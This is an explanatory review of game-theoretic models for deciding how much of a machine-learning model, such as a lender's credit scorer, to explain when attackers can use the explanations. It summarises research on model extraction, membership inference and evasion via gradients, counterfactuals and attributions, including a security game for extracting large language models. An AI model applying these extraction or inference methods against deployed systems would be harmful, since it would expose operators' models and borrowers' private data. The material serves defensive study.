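# Game-theoretic models of how much of a machine-learning system to explain when attackers can learn from the explanations

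## The operator, the users and the game between them

Many organisations use machine-learning models to make decisions about people, and in some fields the law requires them to explain those decisions. An explanation helps the person who receives it, but it also reveals something about the model. Attackers can collect explanations to help them copy the model, find out whose data it was trained on or evade it. A small research literature treats the choice of how much to explain as a game between the operator (whoever runs the model and decides what to explain) and the people who query it.

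The running example is a lender that uses a model to estimate the probability that an applicant will default, and refuses the loan when the estimate is above a cut-off. One applicant has a short credit history, uses most of her available credit, has missed a payment and recently applied to several other lenders. The lender refuses her and has to decide what to tell her. It doesn't know whether she is a real applicant who wants to qualify next year or one of several hundred invented applicants that a competitor is using to work out how the model scores people.

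### How much the lender can reveal

In the United States, Regulation B requires consumer lenders to give the principal reasons for refusing credit. Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, published by the federal consumer finance regulator, the CFPB, telling an applicant only that she missed a qualifying score is "insufficient". The official interpretation, in the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, gives lenders a lot of discretion beyond that minimum. More than four reasons are unlikely to help, and the lender needn't describe how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB withdrew its guidance on complex algorithms in 2025, but the duty to give reasons still stands, as Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*.

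European law also sets a minimum for what an operator must explain. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on an Austrian case in which a mobile phone company had turned a customer away after an automated credit check. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. An operator that considers the details a trade secret must disclose them to a court or supervisory authority for assessment, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects* (2025).

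Above these floors the lender can choose the explanation granularity, meaning how much an explanation reveals, from a bare decision to the whole model. The numbers for the refused applicant come from an example by Shanklin and colleagues. The model's score is the log-odds of default, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) for a default probability *p*, so a higher score is worse. A short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit in use) add 4 to the score, but only when they occur together. The missed payment adds 3 and the recent credit inquiries add 2.5, each independently of the rest. Suppose also that the applicant's score is 3.5 above the cut-off, which is an invented figure.

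| Explanation | What the applicant would read |
|---|---|
| Decision only | Refused. |
| Score | Refused; score 3.5 above the cut-off. |
| Most important features | Refused, mainly because of a missed payment and recent inquiries. |
| Full feature attribution (a number for each feature's influence on the output) | Missed payment 3, inquiries 2.5, credit history 2, utilisation 2. |
| Counterfactual explanation (a change to the input that would have changed the decision) | With low utilisation, the lender would have approved the loan. |
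| Published model | The formula and the cut-off. |

The attribution in the fourth row uses Baseline Shapley, a method that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for refusal notices. It starts from the profile of an approved applicant and switches the features one at a time to the refused applicant's values, recording how far each switch moves the score. It then averages each feature's effect over every possible order of switching. Whichever of credit history and utilisation is switched second triggers the whole penalty of 4, and each is second in half of the orders, so each gets 2.

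The attribution and the counterfactual are both true of the same model, but they can lead the applicant to different actions. A notice that names the two largest contributions leaves out utilisation, yet lowering utilisation takes 4 off the score and gets her the loan. Clearing the missed payment takes off only 3, which isn't enough.

The table is therefore only partly ordered by how much each explanation reveals. A reasonable test is that one explanation reveals at least as much as another if anyone who has the first could work out the second without going back to the model. By this test, the published model reveals at least as much as anything else in the table, provided the reader also knows how the lender computes its explanations. The full attribution reveals at least as much as the list of most important features. But nobody can derive the counterfactual from the attribution, because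 a simpler model in which the four features contribute 2, 2, 3 and 2.5 independently would produce the same attribution, and in that model lowering utilisation would leave the applicant 1.5 above the cut-off. Nor can anyone derive the attribution from the counterfactual, which contains nothing about missed payments. The score and the list of features also cannot be derived from each other.

The statistician David Blackwell worked out the general version of this ordering in the 1950s, in which the reader can add random noise to the information as well as calculate from it. If one source ranks above another, every decision-maker does at least as well with the higher one, whatever their goals. If neither ranks above the other, which one is better depends on the decision-maker. So if the lender swaps an attribution for a counterfactual, the change may help one kind of attacker and hinder another,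 which means "explain less" isn't always a well-defined instruction.

The choice also matters for honest applicants. In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) argue that the two styles serve different goals. Principal reasons justify the decision by telling the applicant what the lender held against her, but often not how much or even in which direction a feature would have to change. A counterfactual gives her practical advice. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), an applicant with an income of £30,000 would have got the loan with £45,000. But by concentrating on what is easiest to change, a counterfactual can conceal that the decision depended mostly on something the applicant can't change.

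The number of explanations also affects how much the operator reveals. A single counterfactual may not suit the person who gets it, so some researchers propose offering several different ones, or an interactive tool for trying out changes. Barocas and colleagues warn that either approach can reveal enough to reconstruct the model. If anyone can request a modest explanation a thousand times, the answers together may reveal nearly as much as the option in the last row of the table.

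### Who is asking

An attacker, here, is a user who queries the system in order to copy it, evade it or extract private information. Building a working copy of a model from its answers to queries is called model extraction. The attacker collects or makes up inputs, submits them, and trains a substitute model on the answers. *A View on Vulnerabilites*, a survey of more than 70 publications by Pachl, Langer and colleagues, uses a stolen credit-scoring model as its example and collects experiments in which explanations sharply reduce the number of queries an attacker needs.

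Membership inference means finding out whether a given record was in the training data. A lender trains its model on past borrowers, so a positive answer may reveal that a particular person once borrowed there. One version of the attack uses the variance among the numbers in an attribution. Models tend to fit their training records more closely than new ones, and the attacker takes low variance as a sign that the record was in the training data. *Towards a Game-theoretic Understanding of Explanation-based Membership Inference Attacks* (Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues, 2024) studies how an attacker could find the right threshold for "low" by querying repeatedly.

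In evasion, the attacker looks for an input that the model gets wrong in the attacker's favor, such as a fraudulent application that it approves. An explanation helps by showing which features are worth altering. *SoK* (2022), a survey of explainable machine learning in computer security, groups extraction, membership inference and model inversion (the reconstruction of training data from a model's output) as attacks on confidentiality. It classes attacks that induce outcomes of the attacker's choosing as attacks on integrity and availability. This division helps in working out what the lender stands to lose, because a rival who has copied the model keeps the copy, while an evader has to succeed again with every loan.

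Many people who respond to explanations are doing none of this. A strategic applicant is a person judged by the model who changes their features to get a better decision, without necessarily meaning harm. Research on such applicants, known as strategic classification, overlaps with research on attackers, and the two are easily confused. Someone who pays down a credit card after reading the counterfactual above has become a safer borrower, which should please the lender, but someone who moves the same debt to a place the credit file doesn't cover has only improved their score. Barocas and colleagues treat this kind of gaming as one case of a general gap between features and actions, because there are usually several ways to change a number and the lender had only one of them in mind. Neither borrower is trying to steal the model. Gaming and theft are different problems for a lender, so a game-theoretic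 analysis of one shouldn't be cited as a result about the other.

The lender may struggle to tell honest users from malicious ones because, as Kumari and colleagues note, both can send the same queries and differ only in their intention.

### The game, with invented numbers

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how well each player does under every combination of strategies. In the table below, the lender chooses between detailed explanations and brief reasons. The user, who would copy the model if it were worthwhile, chooses between attacking and behaving like an ordinary customer. The numbers are invented, and the lender's payoff comes first in each cell.

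| | User attacks | User behaves honestly |
|---|---|---|
| Lender explains in detail | −3, 3 | 4, 0 |
| Lender gives brief reasons | −1, −1 | 2, 0 |

A player's best response is the choice that gives that player the best result, given what the others do. If the user behaves honestly, the lender's best response is to explain in detail, which gives it a payoff of 4 instead of 2. If the lender explains in detail, the user's best response is to attack. The lender then does better by giving brief reasons. Brief reasons make an attack not worth the effort, so the user goes back to behaving honestly, and the lender's best response is again to explain in detail.

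A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. The cycle just described shows that this game has no equilibrium in fixed choices, but it does have one in mixed strategies, where players choose at random with fixed probabilities. If the lender explains in detail with probability *p*, an attack gives the user an average payoff of 3*p* − (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1, which equals the 0 from honest behaviour when *p* = 1/4. If the user attacks with probability *q*, the lender averages 4 − 7*q* from detailed explanations and 2 − 3*q* from brief reasons, and these are equal when *q* = 1/2. With those probabilities, neither player can gain by switching, and the lender's average payoff is 0.5.

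So far the two players have chosen without seeing each other's choice. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits first and a follower responds after seeing the commitment. If the lender commits to brief reasons, the user stays honest and the lender gets 2. The lender can do better by committing to give detailed explanations at random for slightly fewer than one refusal in four. An attack then loses money on average, so the user stays honest and the lender gets almost 2.5. These odds are practically the same as in the Nash equilibrium, so the whole gain over that equilibrium comes from the user having seen the commitment. The gain also depends on the user seeing only the odds, because a user who knew which explanation was coming would attack whenever it was the detailed one.

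The example doesn't yet include the lender's ignorance of which users are malicious. Game theorists represent this with a private type, a characteristic that a player knows about themselves but the other players don't. Suppose a user is honest with probability *h* and otherwise malicious, and that honest users never attack. Even if every malicious user attacks, the lender does better to explain in detail as long as *h* is above 1/2. If nine in ten users are honest, detailed explanations give the lender an average payoff of 3.3, more than the 2.5 it could get by deterring all attacks, so it explains in detail and accepts some theft. But if the lender loses 19 instead of 3 from a successful attack, and malicious users are still sure to attack, detailed explanations are worthwhile only when more than nine in ten users are honest. Conclusions of this kind are very sensitive to the payoffs, which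 nobody has measured in the example and which a real lender might also find hard to measure.

In a signalling game, one player has a private type that the other infers from behaviour. Kumari, Jadliwala and colleagues (2022), in *A Game-theoretic Understanding of Repeated Explanations in ML Models*, model repeated requests for explanations as such a game. The operator starts with a belief about how likely the user is to be honest and updates it by Bayes' rule as it observes the user's behaviour. It then decides how much noise to add to the explanations and when to block the user. A malicious user imitates an honest one as long as this is beneficial, and past a certain point randomises between imitating and attacking.

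### Two other things called games

Shapley values, like those behind the attribution of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2, also come from game theory, but from the cooperative branch, where players produce something jointly and the question is how to divide it fairly. When a lender uses Shapley values to explain a refusal, the "players" are features such as utilisation, which have no interests and make no choices, and the difference between two scores is divided among them. A paper can therefore call its explanations game-theoretic without modelling an attacker.

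Cryptographers use "game" in a third sense, where a "security game" is a test procedure that defines what it means for an attacker to succeed. *Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) sets one up for the extraction of large language models. A challenger runs the model, and an adversary has a fixed budget of queries with which to train a copy. The adversary's "advantage" is how much those queries increase the copy's usefulness, and the adversary wins if the advantage exceeds a set threshold. The paper's defence steers suspected thieves towards accurate but useless knowledge, so that they waste their queries.

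The definition includes no payoffs for the challenger and does not need an equilibrium. The adversary knows nothing about the defence and always picks the query about which its copy is most uncertain. In a strategic version, the adversary could learn that the operator lays such traps and decide whether to query differently or not at all. We could then work out whether the operator still gained by laying them.

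## What an attacker gains from each kind of explanation

In the lender's game, an attack was worth 3 to a malicious user who got detailed explanations and −1 to one who got brief reasons, so the extra detail was worth 4 to the attacker. These numbers were invented, and a realistic payoff function needs an estimate of that difference based on evidence. No estimate in money seems to exist, but computer scientists have measured how much explanations improve attacks on test models.

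Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday (2026), in *SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI*, reviewed 25 studies of such attacks. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", and the 2022 survey mentioned earlier is a different work.) They define the marginal leakage of an explanation as

*M*(outputs, explanations, *K*, *Q*) − *M*(outputs, *K*, *Q*),

where *M* is a measure of the attacker's success, *K* is what the attacker already knows and *Q* is the number of queries. Everything except the explanation has to stay the same, and in many of the studies it didn't, because a new attack often combined explanations with cleverer queries or better training. In one membership inference attack on image classifiers, even a version with no explanations did much better than older attacks.

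### Copying a model from gradients

The simplest model to copy is a linear one, *f*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ. Its gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each feature, is (*w*₁, …, *w*ₙ) for every input, so one gradient reveals the whole model, as Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. An attacker who sees only scores gets one equation per query and needs *n* of them to solve for the *n* weights. An attacker who sees only approvals and refusals learns at most one bit per query and can only narrow the weights down.

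An attacker who assumed the lender's model was linear could use the attribution of 3, 2.5, 2 and 2 as the model's weights, even though it isn't a gradient. The resulting copy of the model would wrongly add 2 to the score of anyone with only a short credit history or only high utilisation.

Milli and colleagues extended the argument to neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. The output of such a network is piecewise linear, so its gradient is constant within each piece and jumps at the border with the next. Each jump reveals the weights of one hidden unit, up to sign. If the *h* hidden units have linearly independent weight vectors, the attacker needs on the order of *h* log *h* gradients. With outputs alone, the attacker would need at least on the order of *nh* queries, where *n* is the number of input features, so gradients reduce the number of queries by roughly a factor of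 *n*.

They also trained several image classifiers and counted the queries that a good copy required:

| Model | Data | Outputs only | Outputs and gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 1 |
| Convolutional network | MNIST | 1,000 | 10 |
| Convolutional network | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 10,000 | 100 |

For two larger networks, VGG11 and ResNet-18, gradients reduced the number only about tenfold. When the attacker tried to copy a VGG11 using a ResNet-18, the gradients hardly helped.

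Another experiment seems to show the opposite trend, with explanations helping the attacker more on harder datasets. In 2022 Anli Yan and colleagues trained copies on predictions alone and on predictions plus feature attributions, changing little else, so Oksuz and colleagues regard it as one of the cleaner comparisons. The attributions raised the copy's accuracy by up to 1.25 percentage points on MNIST, 1.53 on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 9.25 on CIFAR-10 and 7.45 on CIFAR-100. The gains on the easier datasets were probably smaller because predictions alone already produce a good copy of a digit classifier. The two results are compatible, since Milli and colleagues counted queries saved and Yan and colleagues counted accuracy gained. But someone writing a payoff function has to choose a unit, and the choice affects which models look most exposed.

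Even when explanations greatly reduce the number of queries an attack needs, it may still need millions. MEGEX, an attack that generates its own inputs, needed 2.5 million queries with gradients to reach an accuracy that a comparable attack without gradients reached with 20 million.

### Copying a model from counterfactuals

For a linear model, the closest counterfactual lies straight across the decision boundary from the applicant, so the line between them gives the direction of the weights. *DualCF* (Wang, Qian and Miao, 2022) proves that a counterfactual and the counterfactual of that counterfactual are enough to build a copy that always agrees with the original. *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026) works out how many queries exact recovery takes under various assumptions. In one of its theorems, the number is one more than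 the number of features.

Many models of tabular data use decision trees. A decision tree sorts applicants by a series of thresholds, such as utilisation above 60%, and a random forest combines the votes of many trees. The thresholds divide the space of possible applicants into boxes, and everyone in a box gets the same decision. Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2025), in *From Counterfactuals to Trees*, show that an attacker can rebuild such a model exactly if the operator will return the closest counterfactual within any region the attacker names. The closest counterfactual always lies at a threshold, so each answer reveals a threshold. If a region contains no counterfactual, the attacker learns that everyone in it gets the same decision.

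They measure the attack's efficiency with a competitive ratio, which is the number of queries it needs divided by the number needed by someone who already knows the model and only has to verify it. Suppose there are *s*ᵢ thresholds on feature *i* and *n* thresholds in total, spread over *m* features. They create *N* = (*s*₁ + 1)(*s*₂ + 1)…(*s*ₘ + 1) boxes. In the worst case the attack uses one query to confirm each box and *N* − 1 queries to find the cuts between them, while someone who knows the model needs only 2*n* + 1. The worst-case ratio is therefore

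(2*N* − 1)/(2*n* + 1) ≤ (2(1 + *n*/*m*)ᵐ − 1)/(2*n* + 1).

Khouna and colleagues also prove that no attack that repeatedly divides the space can guarantee a better ratio. Ten thresholds split evenly between two features give 36 boxes and a ratio of 71/21, or about 3.4. Placing one threshold on each of ten features instead gives 1,024 boxes and a ratio of about 97.

In practice the attack needed far fewer queries than this suggests. On COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants that has only five features, it rebuilt 100-tree forests with nearly 7,000 nodes each in about 130 queries on average. Large forests are highly redundant, and the number of queries grew only as about the 0.38th power of the number of nodes. For single trees, the attack's advantage over an older exact method was smaller when the trees were large and the data had many features.

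The main weakness is the assumption that the operator will find the nearest counterfactual inside a region the user chooses. Magara, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CUTPURSE* that few deployed services would do this.

Better counterfactuals don't help every attacker. Khouna and colleagues ran two older attacks that simply train a copy on the model's answers, and these usually did better with approximate counterfactuals than with the closest ones, probably because the approximate ones were more varied. Variety also helped in a 2020 experiment that Oksuz and colleagues describe. An attacker who knew only how each feature was distributed reached about 93% agreement with a model of census data in 1,000 queries, and did even better when the operator returned several diverse counterfactuals at a time. This supports the warning by Barocas and colleagues that offering people several options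 can reveal the model.

### Finding out whose data trained the model

The variance of an attribution can reveal whether a record was in the training set. Training pushes the decision boundary away from the training records, so the model tends to be confident about them, while new records are more often near the boundary. Confidence can lower the variance of a gradient attribution. For example, if a model turns a linear score into a probability *p* with the logistic function, its gradient is *p*(1 − *p*) times the weights. The multiplier is 0.25 at *p* = 0.5 and about 0.01 at *p* = 0.99, so every number in the gradient is about 25 times smaller at *p* = 0.99, and the variance is more than 600 times smaller.

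Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, turned this into a threshold rule. For an attribution φ(*x*) with components φᵢ and mean μ, they define

Var(φ(*x*)) = Σᵢ(φᵢ − μ)²,

and the attacker classes *x* as a member if and only if Var(φ(*x*)) ≤ τ. An attacker who has similar data can estimate τ by training models on it and seeing which threshold works for them. Three such models gave nearly the best possible threshold.

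Half the records in the tests were members, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The rule did better than guessing on shopping records with 600 features and hospital records with 6,170. Both models had overfitted, meaning that they were much more accurate on their training data than on new data (100% against 75% for the shopping model, and 98% against 52% for the hospital model). The rule failed on a dataset of diabetic patients and on Adult, a census dataset used to predict income, where the models had hardly overfitted. It also failed on photographs, despite heavy overfitting, because the variance differed so much from one image to the next. In synthetic data, variance and membership were almost uncorrelated below about 100 features, and the correlation appeared at around 1,000 to 10,000. A lender's well-tested model with a few dozen features is probably closer to the cases where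 the rule failed.

Shokri and colleagues also gave the attacker predictions and explanations together, and the attack did no better than with the stronger of the two alone. The logistic example shows why this might happen. The variance in that example depends only on *p* and the weights, so for a given model it tells an attacker who already sees *p* nothing more about membership, and the explanation's marginal leakage is zero. The explanation could still matter a lot if the operator publishes decisions and attributions but keeps the probabilities secret.

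SmoothGrad averages the gradient over many slightly altered copies of the input. Its usefulness to an attacker depends on the attacker's aim. In tests by Shokri and colleagues, membership inference using SmoothGrad did no better than guessing. But when Milli and colleagues used it for model extraction, it was practically as useful as the raw gradient. An operator who adopted SmoothGrad after reading only the first paper would have protected the borrowers from membership inference but left the model open to extraction.

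*Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) replaces the single threshold used in earlier attacks with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the observed variance would be if the record were in the training data and if it weren't. *DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 explanation methods and found up to 74.9% more leakage than earlier explanation-based attacks had. An explanation's sensitivity and sparsity predicted leakage better than the family of methods it came from.

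Counterfactuals can reveal membership too, because the distance from a record to its counterfactual is another sign of how close the record is to the boundary. Pawelczyk and colleagues (2023) attacked a model of home-equity credit and identified 5.13% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. Guessing would identify only about a fifth as many members at that error rate. Attacks on several other combinations of data and method performed close to chance. *Explanations Leak* (Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger effect on recordings of brain activity, where counterfactuals raised the attack's accuracy from 58% to 77% on a model without differential privacy.

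Explanations that name the training records with the most influence on a decision are the most revealing. Shokri and colleagues could use them to recover almost the entire training set when the data had many features. Some attacks expose the person who received the explanation, whether or not the model trained on her data. Oksuz and colleagues note that for a linear regression with exact Shapley values, someone who obtains another person's attribution can reconstruct that person's private inputs without error.

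### Which part of the explanation helps

Even a fair comparison of an attack with and without explanations doesn't show what the attacker learned from them. Magara and colleagues analysed the parts of an existing attack, Autolycus, which uses explanations to decide which inputs to query next. Some of these explanations come from LIME, which explains a decision by fitting a simple model around it. LIME ranks the important features and, for each numerical feature, gives the edges of the range that the applicant falls into, such as utilisation between 45% and 70%.

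They tested the ranking and the edges separately on six datasets and five types of model. Choosing features at random worked as well as using the ranking. With rankings from SHAP, a popular method based on Shapley values, random choice did better by an average of 0.16 percentage points. But the edges raised the copy's agreement with the original by an average of 6.66 points, and by 41 points for one model of crop data.

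But the edges contain no information about the model. By default, LIME puts them at the quartiles of its background data, the values that divide it into four equal groups. The 70% in the example might just be the level that a quarter of borrowers exceed. Attackers who computed quartiles from their own data did as well as those who got the edges from the operator. On the crop data, they sometimes needed only one record per class. The operator's edges gave a clear advantage, 5.41 points on average, only when the attacker had no data on more than half of the classes.

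Magara and colleagues then built an attack, CUTPURSE, that never requests an explanation. On datasets with numerical features, it beat the original attack, which had full explanations, by 7.0 points. It did slightly worse on purely categorical data, and could also do worse with only 100 queries. The study covers only default settings of LIME and SHAP on tabular data, with an attacker who sees probabilities and knows the type of model, so it doesn't contradict the results on gradients or counterfactuals. It suggests that withholding a detail may achieve little if the attacker can work it out by other means.

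In a game-theoretic model, an attacker playing a best response uses the best attack available, so the value of an explanation is the difference between the best attack with it and the best attack without it. An experiment compares only two particular attacks. Its estimate will be too low if someone later finds a better attack that uses the explanation, and too high if someone finds a better attack that doesn't, as happened with CUTPURSE.

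### From measurements to payoffs

A limit on queries can change how much an explanation is worth to an attacker, even when the number of queries each attack needs stays the same. Suppose a copy of the one-layer model, which an attacker can make from one gradient or 784 outputs, is worth $10,000, a partial copy is worth nothing and each query costs $1. The attacker makes $9,216 without gradients and $9,999 with them, so the explanation is worth $783. If the operator limits each user to 100 queries, the attack without gradients fails and the explanation is worth $9,999. If the attacker can open eight accounts, the explanation is worth only $783 plus the cost of the extra accounts.

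If one explanation ranks above another in Blackwell's ordering, a modeller can safely assume that it is at least as useful to the attacker. The ordering doesn't determine how much more useful it is, and the added benefit in these experiments ranged from nothing to a thousandfold reduction in queries. The ordering also doesn't rank an approximate counterfactual against the closest one. A game that gives each level of granularity a single risk number can therefore apply only to a particular type of model and data, and to an attacker with a particular aim and budget.

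## Whether the attacker should see the operator's choice

The lender's average payoff was 0.5 when it and the user chose without seeing each other's choice, and 2 when it openly committed to brief reasons. The loss from disclosure can be defined as the operator's payoff when both sides choose blind, minus its payoff when the attacker sees the operator's choice first. For the lender this loss is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, so disclosure helps. A recent experiment on image classifiers supported the opposite conclusion, partly because the payoffs were different and partly because "seeing the choice" meant something different.

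### Hiding whether a model has a defence

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) studies evasion attacks that alter an image too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a classifier mislabel it. The attacker can't query the operator's model or read its weights, so the attacker crafts the image against its own model, called a surrogate, and hopes the image will also fool the operator's model. Some publicly available models are defended against such images, usually by special training. The operator chooses between a defended and an undefended model, and the attacker chooses between a defended and an undefended surrogate.

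The operator in this experiment discloses only whether its model has a defence. It never explains an output, so a lender can't use the results to work out how much it would lose by providing an attribution or a counterfactual. The results are still useful because they compare the same game with and without disclosure, using measured payoffs.

The experiment tested nine published attacks on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. It used 181 models, 18 as surrogates and 163 as targets. On average, attacks worked better when the surrogate and target were both defended or both undefended. On ImageNet, undefended targets mislabelled 57% of images crafted on an undefended surrogate and 32% of those crafted on a defended one. Defended targets mislabelled 30% and 33%, respectively.

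Fenaux and colleagues then set up a game for each attack on each dataset. The attacker's payoff is the percentage of images that the target mislabels, and the game is zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. In the blind version, both players choose at the same time. In the disclosed version, the attacker sees the operator's choice before choosing a surrogate. Disclosure hurt the operator in 11 of the 18 games, by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points, and made no difference in the other seven. The paper concludes that transparency can conflict with security.

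### One game worked through

These are the attacker's payoffs on ImageNet for an attack called VNI-FGSM:

| | Operator runs an undefended model | Operator runs a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | 58.16 | 30.01 |
| Attacker uses a defended surrogate | 34.84 | 36.41 |

As in the lender's game, the best responses form a cycle, so the blind game has no equilibrium in fixed choices. A defended surrogate earns the attacker 36.41 against a defended model, but the operator can reduce that to 34.84 by switching to an undefended model. The attacker can then earn 58.16 by switching to an undefended surrogate.

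In the mixed equilibrium, the operator runs the undefended model with a probability *q* that makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

58.16*q* + 30.01(1 − *q*) = 34.84*q* + 36.41(1 − *q*).

This simplifies to 23.32*q* = 6.40(1 − *q*), so *q* = 6.40/29.72, or 21.53%. The attacker's payoff is then 36.07. The attacker has to leave the operator indifferent between the two models, and by a similar calculation does so by using an undefended surrogate with probability 5.28%.

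If the attacker sees which model the operator runs, an undefended model gives the attacker 58.16 points and a defended one 36.41, so the operator always runs the defended one. Disclosure leaves the operator 36.41 − 36.07 = 0.34 points worse off, or about 17 of the 5,000 test images.

### Publishing the odds and hiding the draw

In the disclosed version of the game, the operator can commit only to a pure strategy, one model or the other with no randomising, so disclosure can't help the operator in a zero-sum game. An operator in the blind game can always choose the defended model and hold the attacker to 36.41, so the blind game can't be worse for the operator than the disclosed one. Fenaux and colleagues note in the short version published by the conference that the attacker's advantage can't be negative when commitments are pure. The experiment could therefore measure how much disclosure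 hurt the operator, but it could not have found a benefit.

Matching pennies shows how much it can matter whether one player sees the other's choice. Two players each choose heads or tails, and one wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. When neither sees the other's choice, each averages 0. In an example from *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024), the player who wants a match has to commit to heads or tails first, and loses a point every time because the other player sees the choice and picks the opposite.

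But an operator could instead publish its odds. It could announce that it sends 21.53% of requests, chosen at random, to the undefended model, and keep the result of each draw secret. An attacker with an undefended surrogate would get

0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 30.01 = 36.07,

and one with a defended surrogate would get

0.2153 × 34.84 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 36.07.

Any mixture of the two surrogates also gives 36.07. The attacker now knows the operator's policy exactly and has gained nothing from knowing it.

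This holds for every finite two-player zero-sum game, by a theorem that John von Neumann proved in 1928. Write *u*(*x*, *y*) for the attacker's average payoff when the attacker plays the mixed strategy *x* and the operator plays *y*. The minimax theorem states that

min over *y* of max over *x* of *u*(*x*, *y*) = max over *x* of min over *y* of *u*(*x*, *y*).

The left side of the equation is the payoff when the operator publishes its odds and the attacker responds, and the right side is the payoff when the attacker publishes and the operator responds. The payoff in the blind game is at most the left side and at least the right side, so it must equal both because the two sides are equal. It follows that the best mixed strategies to commit to in these games are the ones players use in a Nash equilibrium, as Conitzer (2016) explains in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*.

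As with the lender, randomising stops helping once the follower can see each draw. Conitzer makes this point about leaders in general. In the ImageNet game, randomising can even do harm. If the operator keeps randomising at 21.53% and the attacker sees every draw, the attacker averages 0.2153 × 58.16 + 0.7847 × 36.41 = 41.09.

| What the attacker sees | What the operator does | Attacker's payoff |
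|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Runs the undefended model 21.53% of the time | 36.07 |
| The odds | The same | 36.07 |
| Every draw, as the operator expects | Always runs the defended model | 36.41 |
| Every draw, without the operator knowing | Runs the undefended model 21.53% of the time | 41.09 |

The operator therefore loses the 0.34 points by revealing the draw, and loses nothing by publishing the policy. Fenaux and colleagues come close to this when they attribute the loss to the operator no longer being able to run the undefended model 21.53% of the time. Their general conclusion about transparency goes further than the game supports, because an operator can be open about its policy and still randomise.

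Cryptographers have a similar rule. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. In the classifier game, the published odds correspond to the cipher and the draw to the key. People can replace a leaked key, but an operator that draws once and runs the result for a year depends on a single secret, which an attacker might discover with a few test images. Drawing again for every request would be safer, but the operator would have to keep both models running.

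Some leaders can't randomise. *Deterministic Stackelberg Strategies in Robotaxi Assignment Games* (Caragiannis, Kollias and colleagues, 2026) studies a taxi company that assigns its driverless cars to riders before a rival responds by trying to get closer cars to them. The paper considers only pure commitments, because a company that chose its assignment by lottery couldn't position its cars in advance and its riders' waiting times would vary too much. This restriction also makes the problem harder to compute. A computer can find the best mixed strategy efficiently, but even deciding whether a pure strategy can keep any riders at all is NP-complete, which means no efficient method is known. An operator that only has to route each request to one of two models doesn't seem to face a comparable obstacle.

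A random choice is harder to hide when the operator is randomising explanations, because the recipient can see which kind they got. The lender that gave detailed explanations for slightly fewer than one refusal in four was safe only because the user had to decide whether to attack before the explanation arrived. If most of the work of an attack comes afterwards, the user can wait for a detailed explanation and then start.

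### How much weight the differences can bear

A real attacker would choose the attack as well as the surrogate. When Fenaux and colleagues allow this, the operator's loss from disclosure falls to 0.18 points on ImageNet and zero on CIFAR-10. The count of 11 games out of 18 therefore includes attacks that a sensible attacker wouldn't use. The largest loss, 1.04 points, is for AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, which made defended models mislabel 25.05% of images, compared with 29.47% for VNI-FGSM.

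The payoffs also include images that the models would have mislabelled anyway. With no attack at all, the undefended ImageNet models were wrong on 24.22% of images and the defended ones on 28.34%. If these errors are subtracted, the VNI-FGSM game becomes:

| | Operator runs an undefended model | Operator runs a defended model |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker uses an undefended surrogate | 33.94 | 1.67 |
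| Attacker uses a defended surrogate | 10.62 | 8.07 |

Now the defended model is better for the operator whichever surrogate the attacker uses, so the operator has no reason to randomise and loses nothing by disclosing its choice. It ran the undefended model some of the time only because that model makes fewer mistakes on ordinary images. The same subtraction in all 18 games gives a loss from disclosure in four of them. The largest loss is 0.27 points and the smallest is below 0.001.

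An operator that cares about overall accuracy should still count ordinary mistakes. But the original payoffs then assume that attackers have altered every image, and most operators also have honest users. Suppose attackers alter a share *a* of the images. Against an undefended surrogate, the undefended model has a total error of 24.22 + 33.94*a* and the defended one has 28.34 + 1.67*a*, so the undefended model is better when *a* is below about 13%. It is also better against a defended surrogate, so at these rates the operator should always run it and gains nothing by hiding its choice.

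Sampling error is also a problem with such small differences, and neither version of the paper reports standard errors or confidence intervals. For a single model that mislabels 36% of 5,000 images, the standard error is about 0.68 points, twice the loss from disclosure in the worked example. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because the payoffs are averages over several models and every comparison uses the same images, but the averages alone aren't enough to calculate how much smaller.

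The choice of models adds to the uncertainty. The ImageNet results rest on 17 defended targets, and the games use only the defended surrogate with median robustness for each dataset. With the most robust of the three surrogates the study tried, the loss in the worked example would have been 0.41 points, and with the least robust 0.53. An operator trying to save the 0.34 points would also have little room for error. If it ran the undefended model more than 22.7% of the time, instead of the ideal 21.53%, it would do worse than by always running the defended one.

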